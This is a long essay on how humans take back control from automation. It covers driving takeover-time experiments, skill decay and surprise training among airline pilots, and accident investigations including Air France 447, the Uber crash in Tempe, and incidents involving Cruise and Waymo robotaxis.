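A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels 76 metres if the driver takes 2.72 seconds to make a first input. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* gives an idea of how much longer drivers take to regain full control. The experimenters compared drivers' behaviour across time windows that began every two seconds after a takeover. The variability of drivers' steering kept changing until the window that began at 8 seconds.

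Adding the two figures gives 10.7 seconds from the request to settled steering, or about 298 metres. A driver who gets a takeover request seven seconds before an obstacle has 194 metres. On these figures, the driver touches the controls nearly 120 metres before the obstacle, but the steering doesn't settle until about 100 metres past it. The sum is only an illustration, because the two times come from different experiments and anyone swerving round an obstacle is bound to be steering. Still, a designer who looked only at the 2.72 seconds would think this driver had plenty of time.

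The drivers' arousal, measured by skin conductance, took longer to settle than their steering. It was still changing between the time windows that began at 10 and 12 seconds. A driver in that state may keep to the lane well and still be poorly prepared to deal with a second hazard.

Drivers who respond faster can also respond worse. In the 51 road studies, shorter takeover times were associated with sharper braking and swerving, more wandering in the lane and a moderate rise in crashes. A sudden hazard would produce both a fast response and a bad outcome, so this doesn't prove that responding quickly causes crashes. A simulator test provides more direct evidence. Drivers had either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle, and both groups could take over within a couple of seconds. Drivers with five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots, while those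 with seven used some of the extra time to decide what to do.

Giving people more time to take over hardly delays their first response. Across the 51 studies, each extra second in the time budget lengthened takeover time by 1.8 per cent, so ten more seconds would add about half a second to a response of 2.7 seconds. That leaves nearly all of the added time for looking, deciding and completing the manoeuvre.

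Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond what a driver needs, then worsen once it is much too long. A driver who gets a request long before there is anything to see may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The review doesn't say which budget is best, and there may not be a single best one because drivers and scenes differ so much.

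The factors that make a takeover fast may differ from those that make it good. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) put 57 drivers through nine takeovers each on a simulated motorway at 100 km/h. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Drivers also did a memory task, watching a blue box jump around a screen and pressing a button when it returned to an earlier position. Three beeps and a line of text then signalled that they should take over, seven seconds before they would hit a crash ahead.

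The experimenters measured situation awareness with questionnaires and eye tracking. They also measured spare capacity, which is the driver's ability to do the task minus what the task demands. Drivers with better awareness responded sooner, especially in their more reflexive reactions. But spare capacity affected the quality of the takeover more than awareness did, as measured by both the drivers' own ratings and the path the car took.

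This would explain how someone can fully understand the situation and still handle the manoeuvre badly, if the manoeuvre and everything else happening at once are too much for them. However, drivers filled in the questionnaires after each takeover, and someone who has just got safely round a crash may well feel capable as a result. The analysis used these measures to predict outcomes, so it can't show whether feeling capable led to a better takeover or resulted from one.

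### When extra information helps

The most useful information is that the person needs to take over. In the 51 studies, takeover times were 64.7 per cent shorter with a takeover alert than without one. At that rate, a driver who needed 6 seconds without an alert would need just over 2 with one. When a system fails silently, the person gets none of this benefit.

Adding a second kind of signal helps drivers take over slightly faster, but adding a third may not. Yoon and colleagues tested every combination of light, sound and vibration. Drivers on a phone call took 2.56 seconds to take over with a visual signal alone, 2.11 seconds with a visual signal and a sound, and 2.22 seconds with all three. For drivers watching a video, the times were 2.42, 1.97 and 1.95 seconds. These gains are small compared with the variation between drivers, whose times had a standard deviation of about one second.

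Drivers who respond quickly to a signal can have poorer control of the vehicle. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which some interfaces made drivers react faster but act less well. Vibrating seats can likewise speed up a takeover but make the steering less stable, as Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. The vibration prompts the driver to act but doesn't indicate what to do.

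The best place for a warning depends on where the person is looking. Takeover times in the 51 studies were 14.8 per cent shorter with head-up displays, which put information in the driver's line of sight through the windscreen. But Gomaa and colleagues don't recommend them for every situation. They ran one simulator study with 37 people on time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, and another with 29 people on where to show the warning. Participants were typing or searching for something on a tablet when the takeover request came.

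Gomaa and colleagues suggest a head-up display and a longer time budget for harmless events in complicated surroundings. For hazardous events in simple surroundings, they suggest a shorter time budget and a display on the console, because a driver looking down at the tablet may not notice a message on the windscreen. Two small studies are not enough to support allowing less time for hazards, given how much time the slowest drivers need.

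Advice about what to do can slow people down even when everything is working. In the experiment with the coloured boxes, students dealt with fewer boxes when the computer helped to generate strategies than when they made their own plans. Kaber and Endsley suspected that the planning work had overloaded them. Reading a list of options and deciding whether to believe it takes time, so a worker with two minutes to keep two aircraft apart may be better off with a clear fact about them than with several suggestions.

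Remote supervisors face a different problem, because they rely entirely on what the equipment sends them to understand the situation. Wang, Xing and colleagues tested whether touch could help. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University supervised a simulated car or drone through four camera views. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles approached it from about 50 metres away at 15 metres a second, which left just over three seconds before they reached it. Hazards could approach the car from eight places and the drone from 14, spread over three heights.

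Participants worked with the cameras, with a vest that vibrated on the side the hazard was coming from, or with both. With the vest, even when the screens were off, they rated their awareness higher than with the cameras alone and reported no more workload. They reported more demand, less understanding and a heavier workload when watching over the drone than when watching over the car, which is a warning to any company that expects one person to supervise both.

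Several limitations weaken the result for the vest. Participants rated their own awareness, and the paper cites a comparison in which such ratings followed people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. The participants' task was to observe and report, so nobody took control. The vest got its information from a simulation that tracked every vehicle's position, whereas a real vest would depend on the vehicle's sensors. If those missed a hazard, the vest would stay still, and a supervisor could easily take that to mean all was well.

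These signals indicate only that something is wrong or where the problem is, not what the automation has just done, what it was planning or which data are doubtful. There are good theoretical reasons to include those last three items on the handover list, but these experiments provide no evidence for or against doing so.

### When no warning comes

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, studied silent failures in simulated air traffic control. Participants accepted aircraft into their sector and handed them on, while an automated tool found and resolved conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). Sometimes the tool missed a conflict, and the participant had to spot it and intervene. Participants periodically rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation.

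The experimenters compared each person's trust with their own average. This matters because trusting and suspicious people might also differ in other ways, such as skill or interest in the task. When people with average or high trust trusted the tool more than usual, they were slower to respond to the next conflict the tool missed. A rise in trust did not slow people whose trust was low to begin with.

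Workers' trust in an AI system tends to grow the longer it runs without errors, so they are likely to be slowest to take over after a long error-free period. A supervisor who knows this could at least avoid treating a month without errors as evidence that staff are ready.

Workload made no difference to recovery. Unexpectedly, a rise in fatigue was followed by faster responses, but only among people who were less tired than the rest. Perhaps they noticed that they were flagging and made an effort. This does not show that tired controllers are safe, because being a little more tired than usual during an experiment is very different from being awake at four in the morning on a third consecutive night shift.

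### From short sessions to long shifts

Participants in these experiments know that something will happen, and it happens soon. Kaber and Endsley returned control to their students three times in ten minutes. Liang, Kästle and colleagues asked participants to take over nine times, each time 30 to 60 seconds after a session began. A train driver, by contrast, may go months between real failures. Zhang and colleagues found that even one earlier takeover in the same experiment makes people faster, so times from repeated trials probably underestimate how long someone would need after months without a takeover.

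A person's first takeover in a session most closely matches a real one, but averaging nine attempts obscures how the first one went. The 18 pooled experiments also can't show whether experiencing an automation failure in training would reduce the lumberjack effect, because none of them included such training.

Cleaning data can also remove the cases an operator most needs to know about. Liang, Kästle and colleagues began with 513 takeovers and left out 16 because the driver either took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched the car to manual. This was sensible for measuring reaction time, but on a road, a driver who turns the wheel and forgets the button may not have taken over at all. The 16 cases are 3 per cent of the total, and a service with a thousand takeovers a year could not ignore even a fraction of that rate.

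The choice of participants and roads further limits how widely the results apply. Drivers in that experiment had to be able to drive without glasses, which excludes many experienced bus and lorry drivers. Takeover requests came only on straight roads, to avoid simulator sickness. Participants in any simulator are also in no danger, which could make them calmer or more careless than they would be in traffic.

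Some findings should still apply to long shifts, because they depend on how attention works and a longer shift is unlikely to reverse them. Workers whose eyes and hands are busy, whether with a phone or a clipboard, will start to take over later. People who are looking elsewhere will miss a visual warning. Complicated traffic will slow a takeover, and workers will take longer to notice a silent failure as their trust in the system grows. A long shift probably increases this last delay, since trust has more time to build.

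These times don't apply to remote assistants or controllers. The average of 2.72 seconds is for car drivers who were already in the seat, facing the road, and who had to steer or brake. A remote assistant has to open a new case and work out which street the car is in before reaching the point where those drivers started. A controller often responds first by asking a question over the radio, and the situation keeps developing while someone answers.

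Measures of quality carry over better than measures of speed, but operators would have to reset the limits. A car driver who brakes hard for a stationary vehicle and stops in time has taken over successfully by the usual standard. If a bus driver does the same with 30 people standing in the aisle, several passengers may end up in hospital even if the bus doesn't hit anything.

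## Experiments on keeping manual skills

Drivers in takeover experiments usually drive by hand in everyday life, but pilots and train drivers who supervise automation may get little manual practice, which puts them at risk of skill decay, the loss of unpractised abilities that Bainbridge described. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on retaining skills, compares this problem with that of soldiers, who must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real in their careers.

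A takeover uses at least four skills. For example, if a metro's automatic operation fails between stations, the driver has to drive the train to a station manually. This takes physical control, to brake smoothly and stop in the right place. The driver also has to keep track of the train's position, the next speed limit and the distance to the train ahead, without a display that calculates these. The third skill is diagnosing the fault, since a failed radio link and a failed brake call for different actions. The fourth is coordinating with the control room about who may authorise the train to move.

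Practising one of these skills does little for the others, because people only practise what a session makes them do. A driver who runs one train a week by hand, with a screen showing the target speed, practises braking, but the screen still does most of the tracking. Because nothing breaks, the driver gets no practice at diagnosing faults and little at talking to the control room.

### Which skills last

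Pilots have faced this problem for longer than most transport workers. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

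Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on and with parts of it off, using an airport most of them had never flown to. A copilot carried out any task they delegated but offered no advice.

In the hand-flying tests, an error meant straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or far enough off course for the needle to reach the end of its scale. Pilots made somewhat more speed and altitude errors on arrival when flying by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, a busy phase in which they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments at one level of automation and 2 of 32 at another.

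The pilots had far more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon, and 15 could fly to it. They made most of their errors afterwards, when they had to keep checking the chart and work out what to do next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Four didn't set the final approach course, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot got through the whole sequence without an error of this kind.

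To test how well pilots diagnose problems, the experimenters secretly disabled the alerts that normally identify instrument faults, then introduced three faults. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when an altimeter lagged, only 11 of the 16 pilots checked another altimeter, and 12 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off. When all the airspeed readings were false, as some were before the loss of Air France Flight 447, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

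Lack of practice alone can't explain these differences. Only two pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off, and none practised navigating by beacon, yet the pilots as a group flew by hand much better than they navigated. Seven said their airline at least sometimes trained them to deal with puzzling instrument readings, but those seven handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the airlines' training may cover only a few familiar failures.

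The experimenters also asked pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots who reported more stray thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation). Perhaps pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep practising in their heads. But the experimenters measured stray thoughts and errors in the same session, so a pilot who was inattentive that day could have done badly without having lost any skill. A single test also cannot show how well these pilots navigated before they had a flight computer, although all 16 recalled plenty of early training.

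### Recent practice and precision

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared pilots who had practised a lot recently with pilots who hadn't. In the study, 126 pilots from a European airline hand-flew an approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud. They flew without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that calculates and shows which control movements they should make. The airline picked the pilots at random, which avoided a sample of keen volunteers.

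*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) compared short-haul pilots, who had made an average of 16 or 17 landings in the previous month, with long-haul pilots, who had made only two or three. The short-haul pilots kept closer to the ideal path. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school did. However, the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the much heavier A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, which makes the comparison fairer, but the paper acknowledges that the difference in aircraft could still affect the results.

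In a further analysis of how the pilots steered on the same flights, 78 per cent of short-haul pilots and 57 per cent of long-haul pilots kept correcting small errors on the vertical path, while most of the others let a steady error stand. Leaving an error alone saves effort, so it may be a deliberate choice. An instructor who sees a pilot do this should find out whether the pilot has noticed the error.

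Experience did not make up for a lack of recent practice in Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues' *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. They compared 27 long-haul captains, who averaged 15,000 flying hours, with 30 short-haul first officers, who averaged 3,400. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits for a licence test. If both groups had been equally likely to fail, chance would produce a split this uneven about 7 per cent of the time. But the captains' typical errors were also more than twice as large as the first officers'. These participants were probably among the 126 pilots, so the study isn't independent confirmation.

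Every pilot in that comparison had four simulator sessions a year, but the captains still did not reach the first officers' standard. However, the captains' last two sessions had dealt more with command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the airline taught in the simulator rather than how often the pilots landed. The captains were also about 20 years older.

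Casner and Haslbeck judged hand-flying by different standards, which may explain why Casner's pilots seemed to have kept a skill that Haslbeck's long-haul pilots had begun to lose. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as a needle at the end of its scale. In the Munich tests, a pilot exceeded the limit at one dot on the scale, and the researchers measured smaller errors too. A pilot can therefore be rusty by the Munich measure and still pass Casner's. Both results can be true if hand-flying loses precision without practice but seldom disappears. The Munich approach did not test navigation or diagnosis, so it can't confirm Casner's more worrying findings.

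*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested thirty airline pilots on five basic instrument manoeuvres, flown by hand without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

Casner's and Haslbeck's experiments did not score how well the pilots worked together. The copilots worked for the experimenters, who told them to withhold advice or play a passive part. In a real cockpit, a colleague might have pointed out the wrong altitude or been just as confused.

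### Practising for surprise

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested whether airline pilots recover less well from a stall when it surprises them. Pilots who weren't expecting the stall were less likely to adjust the pitch trim, which helps hold the nose at the right angle, and concentrated more on levelling the wings. Some rocked the aircraft from side to side because they were flying too slowly for the roll controls to work properly.

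Another simulator experiment compared two ways of preparing pilots for surprises. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, practised for about half an hour in a simulated light propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Both groups flew 14 runs in which an engine failed or the rudder jammed. The experimenters told one group in advance what would fail and how to respond, then repeated the same failure several times in a row. They told the other group only that something would go wrong, then alternated the types of failure and kept changing the side and timing of the failure and the wind.

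In the final test, an engine lost power on take-off and the rudder later became almost useless, a combination neither group had practised. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the aircraft turns and rolls, and below a certain speed the controls can't counter this. Pilots could land faster than usual, or use very little power and come down more steeply, but nobody had taught them to do either.

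Nine of the ten pilots whose training had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had rehearsed known failures. Four of the pilots who had rehearsed lost control completely. Three in that group added power when the roll controls stopped working, which made the problem worse.

The unpredictable group had taken longer to name the fault during the practice runs, so an instructor who judged the two methods by those runs might have chosen the worse one.

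The unpredictable group carried over an understanding of uneven thrust from practice. Better hand-flying doesn't explain the result, because both groups handled the controls equally well in a separate test of manual skill. Unpredictable practice had no clear benefit for a different kind of fault. When the airspeed indicator began to read low, the unpredictable group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the other group took 136, a difference that could easily be chance with so few pilots. The tests came in the same session as the practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted six months.

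Operators can prepare staff for surprise without adding training days. *Startle Effect Management*, written for the European aviation regulator EASA, describes a technique that the Dutch research centre NLR and the airline KLM developed for pilots to use immediately after a shock. They designed the training to fit the time and facilities of an ordinary refresher session and gave it to 40 pilots.

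### Beyond the cockpit

Recent rail research gives reasons to expect skill decay in train drivers, but the three studies described here do not measure it. The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026), from the European research programme Europe's Rail, includes a desk analysis of Swedish drivers who move from driving a train to supervising an automatic one. It predicts more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, tested 43 drivers in a simulator to study what they could see. For *Remote Train Driving from the Driver's Perspective*, 15 licensed drivers tried a prototype train by remote control and gave their views on it. To measure skill decay, experimenters would need to test drivers before and after a long period of automatic running, or compare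 drivers with different amounts of recent practice.

The experiments on pilots suggest that controllers, ship's officers and remote assistants will probably lose the most skill in tasks where software decides what comes next, such as sequencing arrivals or planning a ship's passage. AI that recommends decisions could have the same effect, because the flight computer and fault alerts in Casner's experiment were also decision aids, though older ones. A dispatcher who accepts an AI system's plan every day may still issue instructions fluently but be unable to make a plan from scratch. This is an extrapolation from 16 pilots. A company could test it in a simulator by taking the tool away and comparing dispatchers who have recently planned by hand with those who haven't.

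### Workers who never learned the manual task

Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less early training in flying by hand. The pilots they studied had spent roughly 4,800 hours each, about 27 per cent of their flying time, in aircraft without a flight management computer. Mohrmann (2026) reports in *Solving the brittleness problem* that newer training routes have cut trainees' time in small aircraft from 200 hours to 120. An hour in an old airliner doesn't teach the same things as an hour in a training aircraft, but the newcomers still have much less manual experience. Bainbridge predicted this difference between the first people to supervise automated systems and their successors.

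Pilots who are young or recently trained can still fly well by hand. The short-haul first officers who did so well at Munich had left flight school less than five years earlier, on average. They had learned to fly by hand before they learned to manage the automation, and they flew often enough afterward to keep the skill.

A worker who never reached that standard needs a full course, because a refresher can only restore what someone once knew. A short course can give a false impression of competence. Europe's Rail's *Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026) describes a programme in which trainee remote train drivers received instructions and then made three runs with a coach. They picked up the basics quickly but still had trouble keeping track of the situation, judging distances and braking for a target. A remote driver would need to do all three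 if a train stopped short of a platform.

Coarse tests may not detect such weaknesses. Large, Golightly and Taylor note that earlier research, which used measures such as speeding and passing signals at danger, had found that novices performed much like professional train drivers after minimal training. They reanalysed data from 13 novices and seven experienced drivers using finer measures, including how unevenly the train accelerated and how the drivers worked the controls. A company that counted only broken rules might certify someone who had learned little beyond how to avoid breaking them.

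Mohrmann calls crews brittle if they perform well in situations that procedures cover but struggle to adapt when the cause is unclear. He bases this view on accidents and earlier research, and has not tested his proposed remedy, a pilot's role that combines following procedures with working out unfamiliar situations. The training experiment with the unfamiliar aircraft gives his view some support, since the pilots who had rehearsed known failures were the ones who struggled when two failures combined.

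### What to practise, and how often

The table applies these findings to the metro driver. The experiments support the first three rows to differing degrees. They didn't test coordination, so that row is based on reasoning about the job.

| Skill | What to practise | What to vary | What to record in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical control | Driving without a target-speed display | Gradient, passenger load, wet rails | Stopping distance and smoothness, as well as broken rules |
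| Tracking the situation | Working out position and the next speed limit without automation | Route, restrictions, where the automation fails | Answers to unannounced questions about what comes next |
| Diagnosis | Finding faults when no alert names them | Cause, timing, misleading readings | Whether the driver cross-checks, and stays safe while doing so |
| Coordination | Joint exercises with real control-room staff | Who has which facts, how busy the line is | Whether both sides agree on who may move the train |

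The test should use an unannounced failure that the driver has not rehearsed, and the driver's first attempt should be scored. Asking drivers whether they feel ready cannot replace this test. Haslbeck and colleagues report that the pilots Gillen studied rated their skills higher than their simulator results justified.

It is harder to say how often people need to practise. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, models forgetting as

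**R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt),**

where R(t) is the level of skill after time t without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. If a company wants staff to keep at least 80 per cent of their original skill, they must practise again after 0.223/λ. A skill that fades by 5 per cent a month would last a little over four months, and one that fades by 10 per cent a month would last about two.

The calculation is only as accurate as the value of λ, and the pilot experiments don't provide one. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, and Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots by how often they landed, not by how long they had stopped. A single λ would also hide the difference between manual and cognitive skills.

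The experiments give rough bounds on how often pilots need to practise. Pilots who made two or three landings a month were less precise than those who made 16 or 17, but nobody tested the range between. Four months without flying badly weakened pilots' mental skills. Leonidov says airline pilots are usually required to take a check once a year, which leaves three times as long between checks.

A metro company could find out how often its drivers need to practise by randomly assigning them to practise every month, every three months or every six months. It could then test each driver just before the next session, when the gap since the last one was longest. If the three-month group diagnosed faults as well as the monthly group but the six-month group didn't, the company could justify a three-month interval for practising fault diagnosis.

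### Live service or simulator

When workers practise manual control in live service, passengers bear the risk of any mistakes. If drivers made three times as many errors per trip as the automation and drove 2 per cent of trips by hand, total errors would be 4 per cent higher than with full automation. That may be worth accepting if the errors are small, a separate protection system prevents speeding, and practice makes real takeovers much safer. Otherwise the added risk on ordinary trips could outweigh the benefit in rare takeovers.

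Aviation regulators have accepted some of this risk. Leonidov reports that the European regulator in 2013 and the American one in 2017 encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow. The 747 simulator results support this for practising manual control in good weather, but much less for practising unaided navigation in cloud, because three of the 16 pilots went below the minimum altitude. Pilots should practise diagnosing faults in a simulator, since nobody should create a real fault with passengers aboard.

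Inexpensive simulators can be useful. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators may be enough to maintain mental skills, though train drivers who need to judge wet rails will still want a more realistic one. The content of the sessions also matters, and may have affected the captains who spent theirs on command decisions.

Staff can also practise some skills in live service while the automation stays on. A pilot can work out when the descent should begin before looking at the computer's calculation, and a controller can predict a sequencing tool's next instruction. This adds little risk, as long as it doesn't distract them from monitoring. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring of this kind, but they doubt that people can keep it up when the automation rarely fails.

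Moving people between jobs is another way to give them practice. *Flying the Needles* recommends that long-haul pilots switch to short-haul flights more often or fly both. A metro with one automatic line and one manual line could similarly rotate its drivers between the two, so that they practise regularly during normal service. Once the company automated its last manual line, this would no longer be possible, so the company would need a simulator programme in place before then.

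## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators study people who, unlike participants in an experiment, had no particular reason to expect a failure. They often have second-by-second recordings of what the automation did and how the person responded. But they can't repeat the event with one thing changed, so their reports are more useful for learning how a takeover can fail than how often it does.

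### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later it was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, at night and in cloud. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, gives this sequence:

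| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The copilot on the right takes the controls; the aircraft rolls to the right and he pulls the nose up |
| 11 | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again; the aircraft has climbed and lost about 50 knots |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot applies full power and keeps pulling the nose up |
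| 97 | The captain returns |
| 263 | The recordings end |

A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and everyone on board died.

The original failure was mild. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the others for about a minute at most. A simulation showed that if the pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to one side, with little change in height or pitch. Instead, he raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed about 3,000 feet.

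The flight control computers' check for blocked probes worked, and the computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. But no message on the crew's fault display identified unreliable airspeed as the cause. The display listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think the danger was flying too fast. The crew therefore learned at once that they had control, but not why they had it or which data to doubt.

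Other signals made the situation harder to understand. The flight director's guidance bars disappeared and reappeared several times, sometimes indicating a climb. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The stall warning was misleading too, because it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings. Late in the descent, lowering the nose could bring the speed back above that limit and restart the warning, while raising the nose could silence it. At least twice, the pilot pulled the nose up again when the warning returned.

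Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise was set at take-off and produced none of the fault messages that filled the display over the Atlantic. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft cruises much closer to a stall. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, expecting the warning and with their response prepared. The simulator experiment on surprise showed the same weakness in rehearsing known failures.

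The two pilots also lost track of what each other was doing. The copilot who wasn't flying noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The BEA judged these instructions imprecise but good enough for the moment. The nose came down somewhat but the aircraft kept climbing, and the copilot who wasn't flying went back to looking for the fault. Later he took over the controls without announcing it, and the other pilot took them back almost immediately, also without announcing it.

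The captain's return was a second takeover, and he had even less information. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute but was still near the altitude it had been at when he left the cockpit. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He needed to know what they had tried, and above all that one of them had been holding the nose up. The BEA thought he would have had to question them about the sequence of events, and there was no time to do so. Recovery may already have been impossible by then.

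In its conclusions, the BEA cited the lack of high-altitude training and of a clear display of the airspeed conflict, the breakdown of teamwork, and several possible reasons for missing the stall warning. It also criticised the assumption behind the emergency procedures that any crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. This crew was too surprised to do either, so the procedure for unreliable airspeed did not help. The BEA recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

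### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The automated driving system was driving the car at about 45 mph, with a driver at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the car's sensors recorded.

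The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it did not predict that she was crossing. It treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later it placed her directly in the car's path and no longer had room to do so.

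Uber had built a one-second delay into emergency braking to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the driver was supposed to take over, but the driver got no alert. If the software still could not avoid a crash within its braking limits after that second, it would only slow the car gently and sound an alert. It did this 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the car travelled about 3.6 metres in that time.

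The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The takeover experiments suggest the alert came too late for anyone to use, so the driver in effect faced a silent failure and had to notice the woman without help.

If the driver had been watching the road, she probably could have avoided hitting the woman. At 44 mph, a car covers nearly 20 metres a second. Tempe police estimated the car's average braking at 0.92 g, which would stop it in about 21 metres. The driver could therefore have started braking as late as about 1.1 seconds before the car would have reached the woman and still stopped in time. If the woman was visible when the radar first detected her, the driver had 4.5 seconds to notice her, understand the situation, decide to brake and move a foot to the pedal. Because it was dark, a person might have seen her later than the radar detected her,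 but even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

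Uber required its test driver to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The company had a camera pointed at her but rarely checked the recordings to see whether drivers followed these instructions. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. A tablet had made the system simpler to monitor, but the remaining driver had to report unusual events on it as well as watch the road. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests, without fully replacing them.

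The NTSB found that the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the driver's failure to monitor the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with complacency, along with the pedestrian's impaired state and Arizona's lax oversight. The order of these findings isn't a ranking of remedies, because a more conscientious driver would still have been alone at night, watching a system that mostly worked and gave no useful warning when it failed.

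After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and allowed the Volvo's safety systems to work during tests. It also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have recognised the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, the driver would not have needed to intervene.

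### Moving after a collision

The car in Tempe waited too long to act, but a robotaxi in San Francisco did further harm by moving after a crash on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall notice to the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise said the software had mistaken the crash for a side collision and had tried to leave the traffic lane.

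Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor bump, since a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash. But it was dangerous here because the woman was underneath the car. The software needed to know where she was before moving the car, and a remote worker would have needed the same information. A map, a speed reading and a label such as "side impact" would have made pulling over look reasonable. The software was able to pull over without a person's approval.

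In Santa Monica in January 2026, by contrast, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl at low speed and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency number and only later directed the car to the kerb. That seems the right order, but the case was also easier because the girl had got up and walked to the kerb, and she reported only minor injuries. The investigation is still open, and the NTSB's early account doesn't explain how the assistant knew that the car could move safely.

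### The school bus in Austin

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in clear daylight, then passed it after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. There had been no collision, and the car could have stayed where it was. According to the NTSB's account, which is based on video, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it before the Waymo sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane beside the Waymo before the assistant answered "No", and the car behind the Waymo later followed it past the bus.

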